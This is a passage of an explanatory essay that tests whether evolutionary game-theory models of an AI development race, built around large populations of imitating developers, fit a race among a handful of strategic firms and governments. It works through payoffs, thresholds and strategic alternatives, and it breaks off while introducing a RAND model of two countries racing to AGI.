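# Whether evolutionary game theory fits an AI race among a few strategic actors

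## What is an evolutionary model, and who is racing in AI?

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how behaviours spread through a population when the more successful ones gain followers. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) traces the field to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George R. Price formalised contests between animals. Since 2019, Han, of Teesside University in the UK, and his co-authors have applied the method to competition in artificial intelligence (AI). In their models, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them to go faster, and developers who earn less tend to copy those who earn more. The researchers calculate which behaviour becomes common and use the results to advise on when governments should regulate.

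The population in these models usually numbers 100 developers. The real race has about five American companies at the front, perhaps six Chinese ones close behind, and a few governments that can steer them. The method is meant for large crowds of imitators, so it is not obvious that policy advice based on it applies to a few actors who plan, bargain and sign agreements.

### Players who choose

A game, in the mathematical sense, is a situation where each party's result depends on what the others do as well as on its own choice. To write one down you need the players, the strategies open to them, and the payoff each player gets from every combination. A strategy here is a fixed rule for choosing safe or unsafe development. Take two developers, each either always safe or always unsafe, with these invented payoffs:

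| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 4 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 3 | 2 |

Each number is what the developer on the left earns, and the same table applies to its rival. Two safe developers earn 4 each. A safe developer loses the race to an unsafe one and earns nothing. The unsafe winner averages only 3, because its haste sometimes causes a disaster that wipes out its earnings.

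A strategy is dominant if it gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. Neither strategy is dominant in this table, because safe does better against a safe rival (4 rather than 3) and unsafe does better against an unsafe one (2 rather than 0). If the 3 were a 5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which unsafe is dominant even though both developers would do better if both were safe (4 each) than if both were unsafe (2 each).

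A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. The original table has two, one where both players are safe and one where both are unsafe. Both players prefer the safe one, but the definition gives no reason to expect they will reach it.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as one way to choose between equilibria. If a developer has no idea what its rival will do and treats the two possibilities as equally likely, playing safe earns it (4 + 0)/2 = 2 on average, and playing unsafe earns it (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Unsafe is therefore risk-dominant, even though it leads to the worse equilibrium. Two developers who could talk, or sign a contract with a penalty, might still both choose safe.

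### Copying in place of choice

An evolutionary model keeps the payoff table but doesn't assume that developers work out the best response to each other. Each developer has a strategy and receives an average payoff from its encounters, and strategies with high payoffs spread to more developers. Biologists call this payoff fitness. The race models use the same word, but in them fitness determines how often other developers copy a strategy.

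The oldest tool for this is the replicator equation. Write x for the share of developers who are safe:

dx/dt = x × (average payoff of the safe − average payoff of everyone)

If half the population is safe, a safe developer meets a safe rival half the time and earns 2 on average, while an unsafe one earns 2.5. The average over everyone is 2.25, so the safe share changes at a rate of 0.5 × (2 − 2.25) = −0.125 per unit of time. After a tenth of a unit, it has fallen from 50% to about 48.75%, and safe developers earn even less as safe rivals become scarcer. If 80% are safe at the start, safe developers earn 3.2 and unsafe ones earn 2.8, so safety spreads. Unsafe conduct takes over from any starting share below the tipping point of two-thirds, which is the same advantage that risk dominance identified in the two-player table.

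The equation needs a very large population, because it treats the share as a smooth quantity and ignores luck. Among five developers there is no such thing as a safe share of 48.75%. For finite populations, Han notes, modellers need methods that include chance. The AI race models use the pairwise imitation rule, or Fermi rule. Developer A compares its payoff with developer B's and copies B's strategy with probability

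1 / (1 + e^(−β × (B's payoff − A's payoff))).

Here β is the selection intensity, which sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. If β is 1, a safe developer earning 2 has about a 62% chance of copying an unsafe one earning 2.5. The chance is 50% if β is 0, because the payoff gap then has no effect, and above 99% if β is 10. Developers can also copy a poorer rival by mistake. If β is 1, the unsafe developer has about a 38% chance of copying the safe one.

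How strongly a given β favours copying more successful players depends on the size of the payoffs. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the source of the baseline AI race model, sets β at only 0.1. But the prize in its main example works out at 100 payoff units per round of the race, and a player copies someone who earns 20 units more with a probability of 88%.

Mutation is an occasional switch to a random strategy, which represents experimentation or error. The fixation probability is the chance that a strategy first tried by one developer spreads to the whole population. When β is zero, this chance is one divided by the population size, or 1% among 100 developers. The stationary distribution is the share of time the population spends in each state over the very long run.

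Han and colleagues make the computation much easier by assuming that mutations are so rare that a new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The population is then almost always uniform, with everyone safe or everyone unsafe, and occasionally switches from one to the other. If a lone unsafe developer converts a safe population nine times as often as a lone safe developer converts an unsafe one, the population spends 90% of its time unsafe. A reported 90% frequency of unsafe behaviour in this literature is usually this kind of share of time, but it is easy to misread as a forecast that nine developers in ten will cut corners.

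In a large population under this rule, a lone user of the risk-dominant strategy is more likely to take over than a lone user of the other strategy. Harsanyi and Selten devised risk dominance for players who reason, but it also identifies the strategy that imitators favour in the long run. This is an early hint that some results may not require a large population.

The population size (Z) is the number of developers who can copy one another, and the race size (N) is the number who compete in the same race. The baseline has Z = 100 and N = 2, so it already models a race between two rivals. The odd-looking part is the other 98 developers, whose results the two rivals can observe and learn from.

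### Why researchers reached for this method

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts set out the programme in 2019 in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*. They were responding to a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams skimp on safety because building the first powerful AI brings such an advantage. That model, they argued, left out how teams might adapt their strategies over time and how rewards or penalties could change the outcome. Han argues similarly in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) that balanced regulation requires understanding how competition unfolds and how governance alters it, and that dynamic models suit that task.

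A second reason is missing data. Han and colleagues point out that data on the AI race are hard to get, and they cite the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is well developed and widely adopted. This is a fair reason to build a model, but it doesn't favor imitators over planners, since a model of planners can also run without data.

Bounded rationality is probably the best argument for copying. Real decision-makers lack the information and time to compute an ideal plan, so they fall back on rules of thumb, and "do what the successful firm does" is a plausible one. The 2019 agenda does not use the term "bounded rationality", though Han and colleagues write that teams may hold biased beliefs about the risk of disaster. The idea enters mostly through the imitation rule, which requires a developer to know what a rival earned but nothing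 about what the rival will do next. Whether AI companies behave this way is an empirical question.

A looser rationale is that evolutionary pressures may be acting on AI developers, as AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Game Theory* mentions. Such pressures could exist even if no developer imitates another, for instance because careless or slow companies go out of business.

The agenda predicted that several teams would compete at first, but that the race might end up "with only a few or even two (strongest) teams". Its preliminary calculations still used a population of 100.

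### The firms

The number of companies in the race depends on the criteria for counting them. *Leading AI companies*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, credits "a handful of companies and research labs" with the world's most powerful systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them used in December 2025. The table lists these estimates in units equivalent to one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

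| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI. Still, OpenAI's median is nearly three times SpaceXAI's, so the baseline model's assumption that developers are interchangeable does not hold. The order may also have changed since, because Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

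All five are American, which partly reflects what Epoch has had time to study. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) also counts labs with fewer resources as frontier developers if they compete globally on capability, such as the leading Chinese labs. For a study of Chinese job advertisements, Epoch AI chose six prominent developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Adding these six brings the count to eleven, or twelve with Microsoft.

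Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. They are not very far behind technically, though. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei was explaining how much a six-week delay had set back his own company, so he had some reason to stress how tight the race is. But Fortune (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's model Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems at least six months before he and many other observers expected a Chinese lab to do so. The baseline model holds the number of developers fixed and cannot represent a challenger who arrives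 early.

Ownership of the hardware is also concentrated, but among different companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at about a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from these companies and others. Epoch AI adds that SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its direct competitors. A company that rents computing power from a competitor has more to consider than whether to copy that competitor.

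### Governments, and the people who decide

The governments of the United States and China matter most, because the leading firms are in their countries. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI incidents. The same month, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. EdexLive's *Washington voluntary safety pact leaves tech giants to police their own superintelligence* reports that the accord is one page long and creates no enforceable duties.

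The United States is itself several actors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs, and a bill in Congress that would set a federal minimum for AI legislation. Outside the two big powers, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

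States compete with one another and also write the rules under which firms compete. Han puts companies and nations into one population of "development teams", which is convenient, but a government, unlike a rival firm, can forbid a strategy outright.

People within each of these bodies disagree. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei suggested that the government should have the power to block training runs, and OpenAI's leaders argued for shared limits on how capable AI may become. According to the article, many employees at both companies believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies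 can afford. A model that gives each firm or state one strategy leaves out these disagreements. That may be a tolerable simplification, but a change of chief executive or president could then look like a mutation even though it isn't one.

### What the evolutionary approach assumes

Set against these actors, the standard evolutionary model rests on four assumptions.

1. There are many players. The replicator equation needs a very large population and the baseline uses 100, against five to twelve firms and two or three governments of consequence. If one of five firms changes course, a fifth of the population has moved.
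2. Players copy success. A developer switches because somebody else's strategy earned more, and it never asks how rivals will respond to the switch.
3. Payoffs are visible. To copy the better earner, a developer must know what others earned and which strategy earned it, with the cost of disasters included in the average. Safety shortcuts are often secret, and the big prize lies in the future.
4. There is time to settle. Spreading from one developer to all 100 takes at least 99 switches, and the stationary distribution averages over many such takeovers. In the race that Amodei describes, six weeks is a substantial delay.

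## How does the standard evolutionary model turn payoffs into advice?

The baseline model describes a race of W rounds for a prize B. Han and colleagues circulated it in 2019 as an analysis of "the race for AI supremacy" and published it in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020 with the more modest phrase "an idealised AI race" in the title. The model has seven parameters, but in the case that matters most for policy, the advice depends only on how much faster unsafe development goes and how likely it is to end in disaster.

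### The rules of the race

Two developers start at the same point, and each chooses in every round whether to take safety precautions. Taking them lowers a developer's payoff by c and moves it forward one step. Skipping them avoids that loss and moves it forward s steps, where the speed factor s is greater than 1. The race is W steps long, so a developer who always takes precautions needs W rounds to finish and one who never does needs W/s. If W is 100 and s is 1.5, the first needs 100 rounds and the second about 67.

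The first developer to finish takes the prize, and developers who finish together split it. In each round of the race, the two developers also divide a market for intermediate AI products, worth b per round, in proportion to their speeds.

Unsafe development carries two risks. The more serious is a setback, which wipes out everything the developer has earned, including the prize. A developer that is unsafe in every round suffers a setback with probability p_r. This risk is proportional to the share of unsafe rounds, so it halves if the developer skips precautions half the time and is zero if the developer is always safe. The milder risk is detection. In each round, outsiders discover unsafe conduct with probability p_fo, and the developer then sells nothing in that round but keeps its place in the race and its claim on the prize.

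The model has three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer takes precautions in the first round, then copies what its rival did in the previous round. It represents a company that would like to be careful but won't stay careful if its rival doesn't.

These are the settings for the main short-race example:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
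| W | Rounds a safe developer needs | 100 |
| B | Prize | 10,000 |
| b | Market income per round | 4 |
| c | Cost of precautions per round | 1 |
| s | Speed factor | 1.5 |
| p_fo | Detection probability per round | 0.5 |
| Z | Population size | 100 |
| β | Selection intensity | 0.1 |

Mutation is rare, and the setback probability varies from 0 to 1. The values are illustrative.

### What each strategy earns

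Payoffs in this model are averages per round. Two safe developers finish together after W rounds and split the prize B, so each gets B/(2W) per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes all of B after W/s rounds, which is sB/W per round. Two unsafe developers also finish after W/s rounds but split B, so each gets sB/(2W) per round. Multiplying the unsafe payoffs by (1 − p_r) allows for setbacks.

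With the settings above and a setback probability of 0.6, a developer earns these amounts per round, including market income and safety costs:

| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is always safe | 51 | 1.8 |
| Developer is always unsafe | 60.5 | 30.6 |

Nearly all of this is the prize. Market income, net of safety costs, never adds more than 1.8. Han and colleagues call a race early, meaning short, when B/W is much larger than b (here it is 100 against 4), and they then leave the round-by-round income out of the calculation. Dividing what remains by B/(2W) gives a table simple enough to work with by hand:

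| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is always safe | 1 | 0 |
| Developer is always unsafe | 2(1 − p_r)s | (1 − p_r)s |

In the example, the bottom row is 1.2 and 0.6.

The detection probability has dropped out along with the market income. Even if inspectors caught every unsafe round, an unsafe developer would earn 60 against a safe rival, compared with 51 for staying safe. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a developer loses its income for many rounds after being caught, and the short-race results stayed the same because being caught didn't affect the prize. Monitoring could still help in a short race, since the model only covers monitoring that reduces a cheat's sales. A regulator who could disqualify the cheat from the prize would change the bottom row of the table completely.

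Conditional safety makes no difference in the short race either. Against an unsafe rival, a conditionally safe developer falls half a step behind in the first round, then matches its rival's speed and never closes the gap. It finishes second and gets none of the prize, just like a developer who was safe throughout. Similar strategies often sustain cooperation in repeated games, because retaliation lowers the cheat's payoff in every later round. In this race, retaliation begins only after the first round has decided who gets the prize.

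### Two thresholds

One threshold concerns what is best for developers as a group. If everyone is safe, each earns 1. If everyone is unsafe, each earns (1 − p_r)s. Safety is collectively better when 1 > (1 − p_r)s, which rearranges to

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

The other threshold marks where imitators switch from unsafe to safe development, and it comes from risk dominance. Against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer averages (1 + 0)/2 and an unsafe one averages (2(1 − p_r)s + (1 − p_r)s)/2. Safety wins when 1 > 3(1 − p_r)s, or

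p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the collective threshold is 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33 and the risk-dominance threshold is 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5) = 0.78. The 3 appears in the second formula because a safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer gets a double share against a safe rival and a single share against an unsafe one.

### Three zones and the advice for each

The thresholds divide the levels of risk into three zones, which Han and colleagues call compliance, dilemma and innovation. The table shows the zones for s = 1.5, with one example from each.

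| Zone | Setback probability | Example | All safe earn | All unsafe earn | What spreads | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Above 0.78 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.15 | Safe | No need to regulate |
| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | Unsafe | Regulate unsafe conduct |
| Innovation | Below 0.33 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | Unsafe | Leave developers alone |

In the compliance zone, disaster is so likely that developers learn to act safely without regulation. In the dilemma zone, developers would earn more if they all acted safely, but unsafe development spreads anyway, so a regulator can make them better off by restraining it. In the innovation zone, everyone gains from moving fast, and forcing developers to slow down destroys value. Han and colleagues add that a regulator might still help in the compliance and innovation zones by speeding up learning if developers are experimenting rather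 than copying what works.

This advice is hard to follow because the regulator has to know both the speed factor and the setback probability before acting. The advice also depends on two choices about how to count.

Measuring payoffs per round rewards speed itself. Two unsafe developers win the same prize as two safe ones in two-thirds of the time, so their payoff per round is one and a half times as large before deducting for setbacks. If we count the prize over the whole race instead, developers get B/2 each when all are safe and (1 − p_r)B/2 each when all are unsafe. Safety is then collectively better at any risk above zero, so the innovation zone disappears. Unsafe development is still risk-dominant below a setback probability of two-thirds, whatever the speed factor, so the dilemma zone runs from zero to two-thirds.

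A per-round average makes sense if a company can enter another race as soon as this one ends, or if society gains a lot from having the technology earlier. It seems a poor fit for a single race for supremacy, and it leads to strange advice at high speeds. When s is 5, the collective threshold is 0.8, so a race in which every developer has a 79% chance of disaster falls in the innovation zone, and the advice is to leave it alone.

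The other choice is whose welfare to count. This model defines "social welfare" as the average payoff of the developers. In an AI disaster, the unsafe developer loses its earnings, but the model doesn't include any harm to the public.

### What the copying rule adds

No developer in the population actually faces a rival who is equally likely to play either strategy. The fifty-fifty calculation appears because of how a takeover works. On its way from one user to 100, unsafe development passes through every possible mix of safe and unsafe developers. Under the pairwise imitation rule, the odds that the next change adds an unsafe developer rather than removing one are e^(β × gap), where the gap is the average unsafe payoff minus the average safe payoff at that mix. Multiplying these odds over all 99 mixes gives

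(chance that a lone unsafe developer takes over) / (chance that a lone safe developer takes over) = e^(β × sum of the gaps).

Across all the mixes, developers meet safe and unsafe rivals about equally often on average. In a large population, the sum is therefore positive exactly when unsafe development is risk-dominant. Changing β changes how much the sum matters but not its sign.

The effect of β at the standard settings is extreme. With a setback probability of 0.6 and only the two unconditional strategies, the ratio works out at about 10 to the power of 84. The population becomes unsafe and for all practical purposes never returns. At a β of 0.001, which Han and colleagues also tried, the ratio is only about 7 and the population spends 87% of its time unsafe. The border between safe and unsafe outcomes is correspondingly sharp when β is 0.1. Raising the setback probability by less than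 one percentage point, around 0.77, takes the population from 99% unsafe to 99% safe. (The border is at 0.77 rather than 0.78 because this calculation keeps the market income.)

So the imitation rule does less work in the model than its prominence suggests:

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Safety is collectively better above 1 − 1/s | Payoffs alone |
| Unsafe development is risk-dominant below 1 − 1/(3s) | Payoffs alone |
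| Developers will adopt the risk-dominant strategy | Imitation, a large population and rare mutation |
| The share of time spent unsafe | Imitation, with particular values of β and Z |
| Regulate between the two thresholds | Payoffs plus the prediction about behaviour |

The formula for the upper threshold does not depend on evolutionary theory. Imitation gives a reason to believe that developers will follow the formula. Doubts about whether companies copy one another affect that third row, and through it the advice, but not the collective threshold.

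### Races with more than two developers

Han and colleagues extend the model to N developers in the same race. The collective threshold stays at 1 − 1/s because adding developers shrinks everyone's share of the prize equally, but the risk-dominance threshold rises.

For N developers, risk dominance treats every number of unsafe rivals, from none to N − 1, as equally likely. A safe developer wins something only if all its rivals are safe, and then gets B/(NW) per round. An unsafe developer shares the prize only with other unsafe developers. It gets all of it if there are no others, half if there is one, a third if there are two, and so on down to 1/N. Adding up these shares gives H_N = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N, and the comparison becomes 1/N against (1 − p_r) × s × H_N. Safety is risk-dominant when

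p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s).

If N is 2, then H_N is 1.5 and the formula reduces to the earlier 1 − 1/(3s). If N is 5, then H_N is about 2.28. The thresholds for a speed factor of 1.5 are:

| Developers in the race | Collective threshold | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

With five developers, the dilemma zone covers risks from 33% to 94%, and the compliance zone almost disappears. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer who cuts corners, and that developer wins.

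The five developers in the calculation are drawn at random from a population of 100, and they meet different rivals in the next race. There are also roughly five leading American companies, but 0.94 should not be read as the figure for their race, because they face the same rivals each time.

### Long races

A race is long when B/W is much smaller than b. If W is one million, the prize is worth 0.01 per round against a market income of 4, so finishing first hardly matters, and detection and the cost of precautions decide the outcome. Without detection, developers earn 1 per round if all are safe and 2(1 − p_r) if all are unsafe, so unsafe development is collectively better when the setback probability p_r is below 0.5. But conditionally safe developers beat unsafe ones at any risk above 0.25, because retaliation reduces the unsafe developer's income in every round. Between 0.25 and 0.5, safety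 spreads even though developers would earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues therefore reverse their advice for this range and recommend encouraging risk-taking.

In this example the reversal depends on a questionable entry in the payoff table. A conditionally safe developer facing an unsafe rival is itself unsafe in every round but the first, so under the model's rule it should face almost the full risk of a setback, but its payoff includes no deduction for that risk. With the deduction, conditional safety would beat unsafe development only when the risk is above 0.5, which is also where safety becomes collectively better, so there would be no reason to encourage risk-taking. Later papers by the group tie the risk to the conduct of the winning team, which may justify the omission.

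In an article for general readers, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) urged regulators to work out how long each AI race is likely to last. They expected regulation to matter most in the races likely to end soonest.

### What later versions added

Most later work keeps the short race and studies ways out of the dilemma zone. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe developers can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, but doing so also slows them down. If the punishment is severe enough to stop both developers, nobody wins the prize, and an unsafe developer gains nothing from meeting a punisher. The risk-dominance threshold then falls to 1 − 1/s and the dilemma zone disappears. The paper also studies rewards that safe developers use to speed one another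 up.

Punishment of this kind can also suppress unsafe development in the innovation zone, where such development is beneficial in the model. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by letting developers decide whether to sign a binding safety agreement before they race. Only those who sign and then break the agreement face sanctions, from the other signatory or from an outside institution. This spares a regulator from estimating the speed factor and the setback probability in advance.

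*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that every developer is equally likely to meet every other. Placing developers on a regular grid, where each has four neighbours, changes very little. Unsafe development becomes much less common in networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few. Such networks are closer to the real industry than a population where everyone is equally connected, although the simulations use populations of 100 to 1,024.

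Other work includes more kinds of player. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models users, AI creators and regulators as three populations, and finds that trustworthy AI requires regulators to have their own incentive to regulate well. *Trust or Check?* (2026) focuses on repeated dealings between developers and users, without regulators as players. Users in this model choose how often to check a system's outputs.

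The newest extension, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), adds a strategy that earlier race models often omitted, in which a developer starts out unsafe and then responds to what its rival does. With strong selection, always unsafe is the most common strategy when the maximum setback risk is 10%, the new strategy is most common at 60%, and conditional safety is most common at 90%. Models without the new strategy could not produce the 60% result, in which developers start out unsafe but will slow down if their rival does.

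Nearly all of these models still center on a contest with one big prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, argues that AI development need not take that form, and points to shared safety benchmarks, joint testing between labs and proposals to spread extraordinary AI profits more widely. In the short-race table, a safe developer who meets an unsafe one earns zero. If losing the race still paid reasonably well, that payoff would rise and the risk-dominance threshold would fall, even if developers kept copying one another exactly as before.

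## What would a few deliberate firms or states do instead?

Suppose the short race keeps the same payoffs, but two developers replace the 100 companies that copy whoever earns more. Both know the payoff table, each knows that the other knows it, and each makes a single choice after working out what the other is likely to do. Game theorists call such developers strategic players and look for Nash equilibria to predict their choices.

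### The baseline race between two strategic players

In the simplified payoff table, staying safe against a safe rival earns 1, and cutting corners earns 2(1 − p_r)s. Both being safe is therefore a Nash equilibrium if

p_r ≥ 1 − 1/(2s).

With a speed factor of 1.5, this means a setback probability of at least 0.67. Both being unsafe is an equilibrium at any setback probability below 1, because a developer who turns safe on its own loses the race and earns nothing. (If we put the small market income back in, a safe loser earns 1.8 per round, and the unsafe equilibrium disappears above about 0.98.)

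The table compares these equilibria with what Han and colleagues expect of imitators.

| Setback probability | Equilibria for two strategic players | What imitators settle on |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Both unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Both safe, or both unsafe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Both safe, or both unsafe | Safe |

Between 0.33 and 0.67, unsafe development is the dominant strategy and the race is a prisoner's dilemma, so strategic players end up as badly off as imitators. This range covers three-quarters of the dilemma zone.

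When the probability of a setback is between 0.67 and 0.78, it does matter whether developers act strategically or imitate each other. At 0.7, a developer with a safe rival earns 1 by staying safe and 0.9 by cutting corners, so two strategic developers who expect each other to be safe have no reason to cut corners. Imitators become unsafe anyway and earn 0.45 each.

Above 0.78, strategic players may do worse than imitators. At 0.9, two unsafe developers earn 0.15 each, and neither can earn more by changing strategy alone. Imitators eventually become safe in this range, but strategic players who expect each other to be unsafe could stay unsafe indefinitely.

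With N developers in the race, each earns 1/N of the prize when all are safe, and a lone cheat takes the whole prize unless it suffers a setback. Everyone being safe is then an equilibrium when p_r ≥ 1 − 1/(Ns). Everyone being unsafe remains an equilibrium throughout. For a speed factor of 1.5, the thresholds are:

| Developers in the race | All-safe is an equilibrium from | Imitators become safe from |
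|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The two approaches disagree about unsafe development over a range of risks that shrinks from 11 percentage points with two developers to about 7 with five. With five developers, both approaches predict unsafe development at every risk up to 87%.

### How sure must a developer be of its rival?

Where there are two equilibria, a developer's best choice depends on the probability, q, that it gives to its rival being safe. Staying safe earns q on average, and cutting corners earns (1 − p_r)s × (1 + q). At a setback probability of 0.7, safety is the better choice only if q is above 82%. This threshold falls to 60% at a setback probability of 0.75 and to 18% at 0.9.

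Risk dominance amounts to assuming that q is 50%. That assumption is reasonable for a population of imitators, because it passes through every mix of safe and unsafe developers as one strategy takes over. But two companies that have watched each other for years may have good reason to put q at 95% or 5%.

In Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory, players who can see that one equilibrium is better for everyone choose it, and risk dominance decides only when that test gives no answer. By this standard, two strategic players would act safely at any setback probability above 0.67. Harsanyi later gave priority to risk dominance instead, so their work leaves open which test should come first.

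If developers talk before choosing, a promise to be safe is weak evidence on its own. Robert Aumann raised this problem in 1990, and it applies here because an unsafe developer earns twice as much against a safe rival as against an unsafe one. It therefore wants its rival to be safe whatever it plans to do itself, so a company that intends to cheat will promise safety as readily as an honest one.

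A penalty for unsafe conduct reduces how confident a developer must be that its rival will be safe before it chooses safety itself. At a setback probability of 0.7, a penalty of 0.18, less than a fifth of what a developer earns when both are safe, lowers the required confidence from 82% to 50%. If the penalty is above 0.45, a developer does better to be safe even against an unsafe rival, so the unsafe equilibrium disappears.

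A developer needs much more confidence in each rival when it has more of them. At a setback probability of 0.9, a developer with one rival needs only 18% confidence that the rival is safe. With four rivals who decide independently, it needs about 87% confidence in each, because any one of them could take the prize by cheating. Five developers can therefore still reach a safe equilibrium at that level of risk, but it is fragile.

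### Speed against safety

The oldest formal model of an AI race, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, already had strategic players. In their model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adopted, each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, that measures how fast it could develop powerful AI without precautions. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster.

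Teams also differ in enmity, e. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards losing as no better than disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. To overtake, the follower must accept a safety level just below the leader's level minus Δ. It will do so if it prefers winning at that greater risk to letting the leader win more safely. This is the case whenever the leader's safety level is above Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles safety to 0.4. If the teams are level, the winner takes no precautions.

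Adding teams also raises the risk of disaster when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In that case, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(n × e). With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

The least expected result is that disaster can be more likely when two teams know both their capabilities. When μ is 1, those capabilities are on average a third of the scale apart. With full enmity, the average chance of disaster is therefore 67% if the teams know both capabilities, compared with 50% if they know neither. A team that knows the race is close knows that dropping a precaution could decide it, whereas a team that doesn't know the capabilities has to allow for races it would win or lose easily, where dropping a precaution would not change who wins.

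*Information Hazards in AI Races* describes two ways that knowing more about a rival can instead lower the risk. A team that overestimates its rival puts too much into speed, so better information would slow it down. A team that learns it is far behind may give up. Whether openness about capabilities is dangerous therefore depends on how close the race is and on what the teams would otherwise have believed.

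*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies the same trade-off in an economic model of an industry. Firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" if it does. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

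The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. With fewer firms, each expects to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains in an article by the university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

As an invented example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the losers, but building it carries a 20% chance of a disaster worth −1,000 to every firm. Winning is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120 on average, and losing to an equally careless rival is worth −200. A firm with no rivals would not build AGI, but a firm with such a rival would rather win than lose.

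Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI forward, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to the UChicago Harris article, more resources can make AGI safer in a market with few firms, because developers can then spend on safety as well as capability. A limit on computing power would reduce those resources, so it could backfire in such a market.

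A firm that convincingly commits to slower, safer work leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A publicly funded project that puts safety first can have a similar effect. In the baseline model, by contrast, no one imitates a safe developer who loses to an unsafe rival.

### Two countries and one AGI

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND model two countries instead of firms, with the United States and China in mind. In the model, each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to risk, and exactly one country develops AGI.

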